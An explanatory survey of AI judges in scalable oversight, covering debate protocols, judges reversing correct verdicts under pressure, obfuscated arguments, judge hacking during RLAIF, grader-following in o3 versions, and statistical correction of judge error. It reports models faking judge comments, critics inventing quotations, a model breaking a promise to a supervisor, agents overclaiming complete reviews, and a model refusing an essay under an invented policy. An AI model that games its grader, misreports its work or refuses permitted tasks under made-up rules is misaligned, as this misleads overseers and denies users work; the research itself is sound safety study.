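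Going second gives a debater an extra chance to reply and the last word. A developer can remove both advantages by having the debaters write at the same time. The judge can then read each debate twice, swapping the order of the arguments the second time. Because the questions have no right answers, the experiment can't show how many otherwise correct verdicts the order would make wrong.

In the detective debates, speaking first seemed to help. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the culprit may have been easier to identify in one pair.

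Carro and colleagues also recorded each debater's own view before the debates. All four models were more persuasive when arguing for the view they already held. This supports the hope that lying is harder than telling the truth, but only if a model's beliefs are true. A debater that sincerely holds a false belief may have the same advantage, and a judge that shares the belief is unlikely to notice the error.

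The quality of an argument wasn't a reliable sign of sincerity. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments outside the debates, it rated those that went against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant. When debaters could choose a side, they also often abandoned their own view if a description of the judge suggested that it would prefer the other one. A judge therefore can't assume that a debater believes the side it chose.

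The judge picked the same side in about 78–86% of its verdicts on a given question, even though different models were arguing. One side may usually have been easier to defend, or the judge may have mostly followed a view it already had, in which case the debates made little difference.

### Giving way under challenge

A judge can also change a verdict just because someone keeps disputing it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models on 14 tasks, such as identifying unsafe replies, toxic statements and AI-written text. The researchers then disputed every verdict for ten turns, whether it was right or wrong.

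The table shows how often judges had changed their verdicts by the tenth turn. When judges used a 1-to-5 scale, only a move of at least two points counted as a change.

| Challenge | Yes/no verdicts changed | Scores changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 26.7% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 24.0% | 10.0% |
| Claim that an expert disagrees | 26.0% | 12.7% |
| Claim that several reviewers disagree | 43.5% | 39.6% |
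| Mixture of the above | 37.1% | 23.7% |
| AI persuader that adapts its arguments | 54.5% | 44.5% |

The same judges changed only 2–9% of their verdicts when the researchers asked again without challenging them, for example with the arguments in a different order. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest in that test, 2%, but changed 44% under sustained pressure. A developer who tests only whether a judge repeats its verdicts would miss how often it changes them under pressure.

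Repeating a single mild challenge had little effect after the second turn, while the adaptive persuader kept winning over more judges until the end. Verdicts were most likely to change when the nine judges had disagreed from the start. The researchers had chosen borderline cases. In a sample from one task without this selection, the first five kinds of challenge changed verdicts 5–13 percentage points less often, but the adaptive persuader changed them about as often as before.

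Five of the six datasets have known answers. On these, 56–63% of the changes under the first five challenges went from right to wrong, as did 70% of those under the adaptive persuader. Only 3 of the 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge produced significantly more changes towards the right answer than away from it.

These percentages depend heavily on how often the judges were right to begin with. If p is the accuracy before the challenge, b the share of right verdicts that the judge gives up and c the share of wrong ones, then

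share of changes from right to wrong = pb / (pb + (1 − p)c).

When b and c are equal, this equals p, because the judge gives up right and wrong verdicts equally readily. If the judge is usually right, most of the verdicts it gives up are therefore right. The table compares this judge with one that gives up wrong verdicts twice as readily as right ones.

| Accuracy before the challenge | Changes from right to wrong if c = b | Changes from right to wrong if c = 2b |
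|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 60% | 43% |
| 70% | 70% | 54% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

The 56–63% in *Jagged Judges* does not alone show that judges find false arguments more convincing than true ones. If the judges were right on about 60% of the borderline cases, they could have produced that result by giving up verdicts at random. If they were right more often than that, they must have given up wrong verdicts more readily than right ones.

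The expert's note in Brown and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect. For each of the four judges, between 50% and 65% of reversals changed a right verdict to a wrong one, although all four were more likely to reverse a wrong verdict than a right one.

The judges and cases were the same, so starting accuracy can't explain why the figure rose to 70% with the adaptive persuader. The ratio b/c must have risen, by a factor of about 1.6 if 60% is typical of the other challenges. For example, if the judges started at 70% accuracy, they would have given up wrong verdicts about 1.6 times as readily as right ones under the simpler challenges. Under the persuader, they would have given up both equally readily, no longer able to tell a good objection from a bad one.

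A party that appeals every unfavourable verdict puts a judge in a similar position. According to the table, if a judge is right 90% of the time and is twice as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one, 82% of its reversals will still overturn correct verdicts. The judge should therefore change a verdict only when the appeal contains something it can check.

A judge's confidence may not keep it from giving up a correct verdict. In Carro and colleagues' three-member juries of identical models, outvoted judges that were right were slightly more confident than those that were wrong, but they gave way to the majority at least as often.

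### Flaws that neither debater can find

A long argument can mislead even a judge that ignores style and doesn't give in to pressure. Suppose a debater presents a proof with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest opponent has worked out by another method that the conclusion is false, but can only say that some step must be wrong. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, it has a 98% chance of missing the false one.

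Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are correct, and a dishonest opponent says there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge again checks 20 steps and finds nothing wrong. If the judge considered the two situations equally likely before checking, the 20 correct steps should raise its confidence in the proof from 50% to only 50.5%.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran debates with human debaters and judges, many of them on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an *obfuscated argument*, a chain of plausible claims that leads to the wrong conclusion. The debater can do this without knowing where the error is.

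Splitting the argument into parts doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example of counting primes below 64, Bob could always find the false half because he could count the primes in it. But suppose Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime because it has no factors below a certain point and none above it. Bob can run a quick test that proves the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. He then knows that at least one of Alice's two claims is false, but he may have to find a factor to know which one to dispute, and this can be too hard for both debaters.

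If Bob instead picks one of ten parts at random in each of three rounds, he has a one in 1,000 chance of reaching a single false step.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect the prime number example to cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that require factoring a large number. They found no such warning sign in the physics arguments. An honest debater might know from experience that an argument looks suspicious, but it would still have to convince a judge who lacks that experience.

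They did find ways to prevent simpler tricks. For instance, a debater might make a vague statement and later give it whatever meaning is convenient. Under their rules, the organisers save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, and its opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate turned to next, so it can't adjust its answer to suit it.

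According to Barnes and Christiano, a judge can rely on a debate if the argument is small enough to search for errors, or if it would still hold even if several steps were wrong.

### Letting the critic answer with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, proposes a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. Alice, the *prover*, argues for an answer, and the critic Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely each claim is to be true.

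1. Alice answers a yes/no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into a few smaller claims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together. These imply a new probability for the original claim.
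4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction that Alice named, she gains points and Bob loses them. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points and Bob gains them.
5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that claim.
6. Once a claim is small enough, the judge decides it, and Alice gains or loses points according to how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer, and in which direction.

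Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that the whole argument fails because one part is false, while giving each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice then picks a part and says that 90% is too low, and the judge decides whether the part is true. She gains 0.1 points in the nine out of ten cases where it is true and loses 0.9 in the other, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

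If all ten parts are true and Alice knows it, a dishonest Bob who gives the same probabilities is at a disadvantage, because Alice can again say that 90% is too low and this time gains 0.1 points whichever part she picks. Over many debates, the honest argument earns points and the obfuscated one doesn't. In any single debate, though, the judge will usually see one part that turns out to be true in both situations. The method is therefore designed to reward models during training and doesn't guarantee the right verdict in each debate.

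The main theorem shows that an honest Alice can earn at least a certain positive average score, whatever Bob does. It also shows that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can limit her average to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, so her best strategy is to answer correctly.

The first half assumes that Alice knows the right answer to every smaller claim that might come up, and that her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only limited doubt about its conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε.

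A proof in which all ten steps must hold has ρ = 10, since a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the proof fails. An argument from many pieces of evidence can have a lower ρ. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. The majority is lost only if at least two of the eight are wrong. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 20%, which gives ρ = 4.

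This number determines how much training the method needs. With d rounds, the number of debates needed before the points become useful grows roughly as ρᵈ. For three rounds, that is 64 debates if ρ is 4 and 1,000 if ρ is 10. Needing 1,000 debates is no better than picking parts at random in the earlier example.

Alice may lose if she knows the truth but has only unstable arguments for it. Bob needs neither assumption to resist a false argument, so the method fails by rejecting true answers rather than accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical claims, which often depend on every step, to a program that checks formal proofs. Debate could then handle claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

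The theorem shows that certain strategies exist, but training may not find them. The proof constructs Bob's strategy using a procedure that needs the right answers, which nobody would have in practice. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each round, by a factor of about a billion for ten parts, so Alice must split her argument into only a few parts at a time. An earlier version of the theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability, which three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected.

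### Errors that a debater can aim for

Prover-estimator debate still relies on the judge to decide the last small claim correctly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) points out that a developer can manage a judge's random mistakes by asking it the same question several times. Repetition doesn't help if the judge always makes the same mistake on a certain kind of question.

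According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that such systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. The risk is greater than the judge's average accuracy suggests, because a debater can choose where to take the argument. Suppose a judge is consistently wrong on 5% of small claims, and a dishonest debater has 20 unrelated ways to defend its answer, each ending in a different claim. The chance that at least one ends in a claim the judge gets wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

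Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. If three judges each get 5% of claims wrong and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong on only about 0.7% of claims. The debater's chance of having at least one winning route falls from 64% to about 14%. If all three judges get the same claims wrong, the chance stays at 64%, however many copies of the same judge the developer adds.

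Real juries probably lie between these extremes, since Kohli's nine judges from seven companies amounted to only about two independent votes. Carro and colleagues' mixed juries benefited from discussion, but the researchers assigned the statements that the debaters argued for. A debater free to choose its claims could look for ones that most of the jury gets wrong.

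## Training a model against an AI judge

A dishonest debater has to work out which claims a judge gets wrong, but training can find them by trial and error. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), a model writes several answers to each question, an AI judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model will write more answers of that kind, even without any intent to deceive. Getting high scores by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called *judge hacking*.

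### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gets 600 right, makes ordinary mistakes on 380, and on the other 20 gives a wrong answer with a note that an expert has confirmed it. The judge accepts 95% of the right answers and rejects 95% of the ordinary mistakes, but the note leads it to accept all 20 of the other wrong answers. The judge is still right in 931 of its 1,000 verdicts.

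Now suppose the developer keeps only the accepted answers, trains the model to produce the three kinds of answer in the proportions found among them, and repeats this. After n rounds, the proportions are

right : ordinary mistake : note = 0.60 × 0.95ⁿ : 0.38 × 0.05ⁿ : 0.02.

| Rounds of training | Right answers | Answers with the note | Judge accepts | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2% | 61% | 93% |
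| 1 | 94% | 3% | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% | 95% | 90% |
| 50 | 70% | 30% | 97% | 66% |
| 100 | 15% | 85% | 99% | 14% |

The judge accepts each kind of answer at the same rate throughout training. Training helps at first by removing ordinary mistakes. Later it does harm, because a wrong answer that always passes has a slight advantage over a right answer that passes 95% of the time. A developer who tracks only the share of accepted answers sees steady improvement throughout.

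Random errors do much less damage. On average, a right answer earns more than a wrong one by

(true positive rate) + (true negative rate) − 1.

If a lenient judge accepts 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, the difference between the two rates is 0.21. Training is slower with such a judge but still favours right answers, provided all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. If a particular feature makes wrong answers pass, the model can learn to produce that feature instead. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found this contrast across 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one study, a model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the trigger word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared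 with 85.6% without the trigger. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

On hard questions, a model may give no right answers, so an answer that exploits the judge can be the only one rewarded. Many training algorithms compare an answer only with other answers to the same question, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer scores 2.47, but if it accepts six, each accepted answer scores 0.54. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) taught a small model to occasionally give nonsense answers that some judges accept, such as a lone opening brace. They then trained it on mathematics problems with AI judges. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy ones.

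Training can also produce wrong answers that look ordinary. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on grade-school mathematics with judges that had no answer key. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out all three numbers correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

Training against a weaker, 3-billion-parameter judge raised the share of answers to new problems that it accepted from 57% to 91%, while the smallest model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang used known answers as the reward instead, a larger model gained 5.4 percentage points in accuracy, which it hadn't done with any judge, but the smallest one showed no clear gain. For the smallest model, the judge may therefore explain the drop in accuracy but not the lack of improvement.

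### Adding a critic during training

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested whether a critic can prevent judge hacking. The model in training was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems when it had to work them out itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

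The researchers compared three sources of reward:

- **The judge alone.** The model, as solver, writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
- **The judge with a critic.** The same model, in a second role, criticises the solution before the judge decides.
- **Known answers.** A program compares the final answer with the answer key.

With the first two, the researchers used known answers only to measure the results. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six were favourable, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training improved the model in both roles.

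To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and TN count the correct acceptances and rejections, and FP and FN the wrongful ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The lenient judge that accepted 94 of 100 answers was right 90 times, but its coefficient is only 0.24.

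Without a critic, the reward kept rising while this coefficient fell, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's or the critic's, doing so about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete and almost always by 60%. It also claimed that some problems were flawed. That objection was often correct in Ansari and colleagues' physics audit, but a model can learn to make it whenever a judge rewards it. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

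With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| Known answers | 77.30% |

Training against known answers gave a peak 4.67 points higher than training against the judge alone. Adding the critic raised the judge-alone peak by 2.11 points, or 45% of that gap. This percentage is quite uncertain because the figure for known answers comes from a single run. If that run had peaked at 76%, the critic would have recovered 63% of the gap.

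The levelling-off is more useful than the two extra points because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and a model trained too long without a critic loses much of what it had gained. Checking the reward on new problems wouldn't reveal the peak, since the reward rose there too. A comment that poses as the judge can work on any problem, unlike a mathematical technique, which works only on some.

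Slower training may explain part of the critic's benefit. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debates, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A run without a critic at the same slow pace would help separate the two effects.

### What the critic learned

The developer would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic after training. The critic therefore doesn't have to be fair, as long as its attacks make wrong solutions less rewarding than right ones. It was originally instructed to confirm right solutions, but its reward increased only when the judge voted against the solver. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. The reward also overrode the solver's instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but its accuracy eventually peaked about as high as before.

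Some critiques identified steps the solver had skipped. Others were trivial objections to the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. In early runs without a length limit, the critiques became much longer and the judge sided with the critic on almost every problem. According to Google DeepMind's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. A judge that rejects nearly everything gives right and wrong solutions about the same reward, so the solver learns little from it.

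The researchers solved this by penalising critiques longer than a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Peak accuracy was similar with all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated again. A limit can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. The researchers expect debate training to produce judge hacking unless some rule restrains the players.

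Another experiment weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The solver hacked this judge sooner than the standard one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped further. With that extra turn, training against the weakened judge produced a solver nearly as accurate as training against the standard judge with a critic. The extra turn did not help with the standard judge. Slower training may have contributed here too, since only about a third of the examples in the longer debates trained the first solution.

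The arguments before the weakened judge were often dishonest. The critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied with capital letters and accusations against the critic. Even so, the extra turn improved the judge's verdicts.

Other remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of marking one, the solver hacked it faster. Requiring short, numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper. A critic that stayed fixed while the solver trained did no better than no critic. By contrast, the study cites an experiment by Gould and colleagues in which a critic improved accuracy but optimising it added little. They approximated training by selecting the best of many outputs, so the two results may not be comparable.

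A critic that can recognise errors may still fail to convince the judge. The researchers trained the critic using known answers. It learned to classify solutions correctly when they rewarded it for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or changed its verdicts too rarely.

### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

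*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its findings with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. Their solver also became more accurate, but their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse during training.

The two results are compatible, because a judge can make more mistakes and still reward right solutions more than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge is right 86% of the time. The critic then learns to attack every solution, and the judge accepts only 50% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls to 58%, but the average reward is still 0.4 higher for a right solution than for a wrong one, compared with 0.6 before. These verdicts would be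 nearly useless for grading, but they could still train a solver. In Google DeepMind's runs without a word limit, the difference in reward may have become too small to train the solver.

The experiments also differed in how well the model could do the task before training. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of their problems and recognise most wrong solutions. The Google DeepMind researchers think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 600 words. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore have come from the model learning to reason within that limit. Google DeepMind used harder problems, so its model had more to learn as both solver and critic.

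Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed for training, was less successful when tested. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used it to train models with 1 billion parameters on questions about long texts. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in training. But the models may also have been too small for the task, since the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training.

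### Models that follow their grader

A model can learn a trick that fools a judge without having any notion of the judge. It could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Either kind of model is hard to distinguish from one that does what its users want, because all three behave alike whenever the grader rewards what users want.

To distinguish them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then adopted the style its grader supposedly preferred,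 the model was following the grader over the users.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The trend wasn't uniform, and on two of the four main tests the increase was smaller and less certain. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law.

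Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
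| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one case, the late version recalled that the leadership considered a broken promise a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, made the promise and broke it.

The grader in the documents was an automated system for scoring code, so the experiment doesn't show how o3 would treat an AI judge. But a model that tries to predict its grader could deliberately look for a judge's errors instead of finding them by chance. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. On one coding habit, the grader's supposed preference changed that version's behaviour by 86 percentage points and the ordinary version's by 33.

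### What a static test of a judge can show

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of answers before using it in training, and this partly predicts how well the judge will hold up. Across Wang's 12 pairings of a judge and a model, judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69). But the initial error rates were much lower than those at the end of training. The table covers judges paired with the smallest model, each with a cut-off set to pass 80% of right answers at the start.

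| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% |

A static test measures a judge on the answers that a model gives now, but training changes those answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a judge's accuracy among the highest-scoring answers matters most, because training moves the model towards them. *CriticHack* (2026) found a similar problem in training robots, where the judge performed well on average but poorly on the cases that training made more common.

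The judge with the higher average accuracy can be the worse one to train against. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges with accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3%. The more accurate judge accepted an answer consisting of a single opening brace for 63% of problems, and the other did so for 13%. In training on hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three.

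They could predict which flaw a model would exploit first by calculating

exposure = (answers per training step) × (share of answers with the flaw) × (share of those that the judge accepts).

With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of answers and passes the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3% of answers and passes 90% of the time earns fewer than one. In all 12 main runs with judge hacking, the flaw with the highest exposure spread first. It also had the highest pass rate in only six of those runs.

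This test needs samples from the model the developer is about to train and a list of flaws to look for. It also predicts only the first exploit, since in several runs a different flaw later became the main one exploited. The researchers had planted the flaws. Without this planting, they were so rare that a model exploited nothing in 300 steps. Google DeepMind's solver, however, found exploits without planted flaws.

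A developer might instead ask a stronger judge to check the model during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) detected the problem this way. Early in training, the stronger judge, a reference panel, rejected about 39% of the criteria that the weaker judge had newly marked as met, and that share later rose by about 25 percentage points.

A stronger judge can also miss the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b and then used them to train other models. One judge answered immediately, and a smaller one reasoned first. The first agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more (0.88 versus 0.86, where 1 is complete agreement), but models trained with it won its approval while gpt-oss-120b's scores for them fell. Models trained with the second judge received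 rising scores from both that judge and gpt-oss-120b, which looked like success.

When one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, was asked for an essay on habits, it refused, invented a policy that forbade writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, judged the Llama model's answers better than those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. Changing gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick didn't help. A poor result on a static test is a good reason not to use a judge as a reward, but neither a good result nor a stronger judge's approval shows that training will produce correct answers.

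## Measuring the final judge and deciding what to escalate

A developer who doubts a judge can add a reviewer, and then another judge to check the reviewer, but there will always be a last verdict that no further judge checks. Developers often trust that verdict because the judge repeats it when asked again or because other judges agree with it.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured the repeatability of an AI judge's verdicts in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked AI agents to review large collections of files and recorded which files each agent opened. In 774 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. For each of these runs, Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's report and a list of the files the agent had and hadn't opened, then decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it or falsely claimed a complete review.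 The researchers collected eight verdicts on each report, and all eight agreed for 705 of the 774 reports. Individual verdicts matched the majority verdict for their report 97.7% of the time.

One verdict from this judge is therefore almost as informative as eight. However, Smyth and colleagues report no comparison with human verdicts, so their results don't show how often the majority is right. They estimate that 81.1% of the reports were misleading (95% interval 80.5% to 81.7%), but this interval covers only variation between repeated verdicts. If Opus consistently mistook vague admissions for omissions, it would do so all eight times and the interval would be just as narrow.

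Agreement with another model has the same weakness, which can be harder to notice when that model's verdicts serve as the known answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges on 54 folders of code. Experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those 15 labelled the other 39. A judge that matched all 54 labels would mostly be agreeing with that model, which the paper acknowledges as a real weakness.

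### What disagreement can prove

Disagreement between two judges can prove that at least one falls short of a required accuracy, even when nobody has the right answers. Suppose a developer requires each judge to give the right pass/fail verdict on at least 80 of the same 100 cases. If both meet the requirement, they make at most 40 errors between them. But if they disagree on 50 cases, one of them is wrong each time, so they have made at least 50 errors and can't both meet the requirement.

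*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to verdicts with more than two options. The method goes through every possible number of right answers of each kind and checks whether all the judges could meet the requirement. If there is no case in which they all could, it raises an alarm. In principle it raises no false alarms, provided that the questions have right answers.

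However, the alarm in the published example doesn't seem justified. Two graders compared 25 pairs of answers, choosing the first, the second or a tie, and each grader had to be right more than half the time in each of these three categories. According to the published counts, both would meet this requirement if the first answer was better in 7 pairs, the second was better in 13, and 5 were ties. One grader would then be right on 5, 10 and 5 of these pairs, respectively, and the other on 4, 13 and 3.

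Even a correctly calculated alarm can't identify which judge is at fault, and it can't detect errors that the judges share.

### Correcting a pass rate

A developer can use known answers to measure the last judge's errors and correct for them. If the pipeline has several stages, the developer should compare those answers with the final verdicts, because each review changes the error rates.

Let r be the share of answers that the judge accepts, q₁ its true positive rate and q₀ its true negative rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share accepted gives the true share of right answers, θ:

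θ = (r + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For example, suppose a judge accepts 80% of a model's answers, and known answers show that it accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones. Then

θ = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.727.

The model is right about 73% of the time, rather than the 80% suggested by the judge's acceptance rate. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 691 of the 727 right ones and 109 of the 273 wrong ones, for a total of 800.

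The formula corrects this total but not the individual verdicts. The judge has still accepted 109 wrong answers and rejected 36 right ones, and the developer doesn't know which they are. The developer can use the corrected figure to report how good the model is, but not to decide which verdicts to overturn on appeal.

The same correction could move the estimated share of misleading reports well outside its narrow interval. In the original single verdicts, Opus called 80.4% of the reports misleading. If human reviewers found that Opus recognised 98% of misleading reports but only 70% of honest ones, the corrected share would be 0.504/0.68, or 74%.

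The corrected figure is uncertain because the developer estimates q₀ and q₁ from a limited number of known answers. If the judge grades n answers, and the developer measures its error rates on m₁ known right answers and m₀ known wrong ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as approximately

[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

With 10,000 graded answers and 100 known answers of each kind, the 95% interval around 72.7% runs from about 65% to 80%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from having only 200 known answers, so having the judge grade another 10,000 would barely help. If experts instead graded 200 randomly chosen answers from the model, and the developer ignored the judge, the interval would be slightly narrower, about 6 points either way. Lee and colleagues therefore also work out when the corrected estimate is more precise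 than human labels alone.

The known answers used for the correction can come from an earlier model with a different accuracy, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' answers. Training against the judge can change those rates. In one of Wang's experiments, a judge that accepted 80% of right answers accepted 16% of wrong ones before training and 47% late in training. If the trained model were right 30% of the time and the judge still accepted 80% of its right answers, the judge would accept 57% of all the model's answers. Correcting with the old rates would then give an estimated accuracy of 64%, more than twice the true 30%.

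The correction also becomes unreliable as q₀ + q₁ approaches 1. When the sum is 1, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its pass rate carries no information about θ and the formula divides by zero. The lenient judge of code comments, which accepted 96% of right answers and rejected 25% of wrong ones, is close to a sum of 1. Suppose it grades a model that is right half the time and accepts 85.5% of the answers. The developer knows q₁ exactly but estimates q₀ from 20 known wrong answers. The judge would reject 5 of the 20 on average, but it could easily reject 3 or 7 by chance.

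| Known wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Estimated q₀ | Corrected share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 7 | 0.35 | 66% |

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this instability by estimating the model's accuracy and the judge's error rates together and keeping the error rates within a range that the known answers make plausible. This can introduce a small bias but makes extreme estimates less likely. Their method lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Estimating the error rates separately for different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30%.

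Every correction still needs a reasonable number of known answers. In a related task, estimating regression coefficients from AI labels, *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 expert labels because the methods became unstable with fewer.

### How many known answers a judge can save

A judge's errors can affect two models unequally and reverse their ranking, so the correction matters even to a developer who only wants to know which model is better. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes/no questions, gets 80 right, and grades two models by whether they agree with it. Model A is right on the same 80 questions and 5 more, and model B on the same 80 and 15 more. The judge is also wrong on the 15 questions that A gets wrong, so it marks those answers correct and gives A a score of 95. Model B shares only 5 of the judge's errors and scores 85, even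 though it answered 10 more questions correctly than A.

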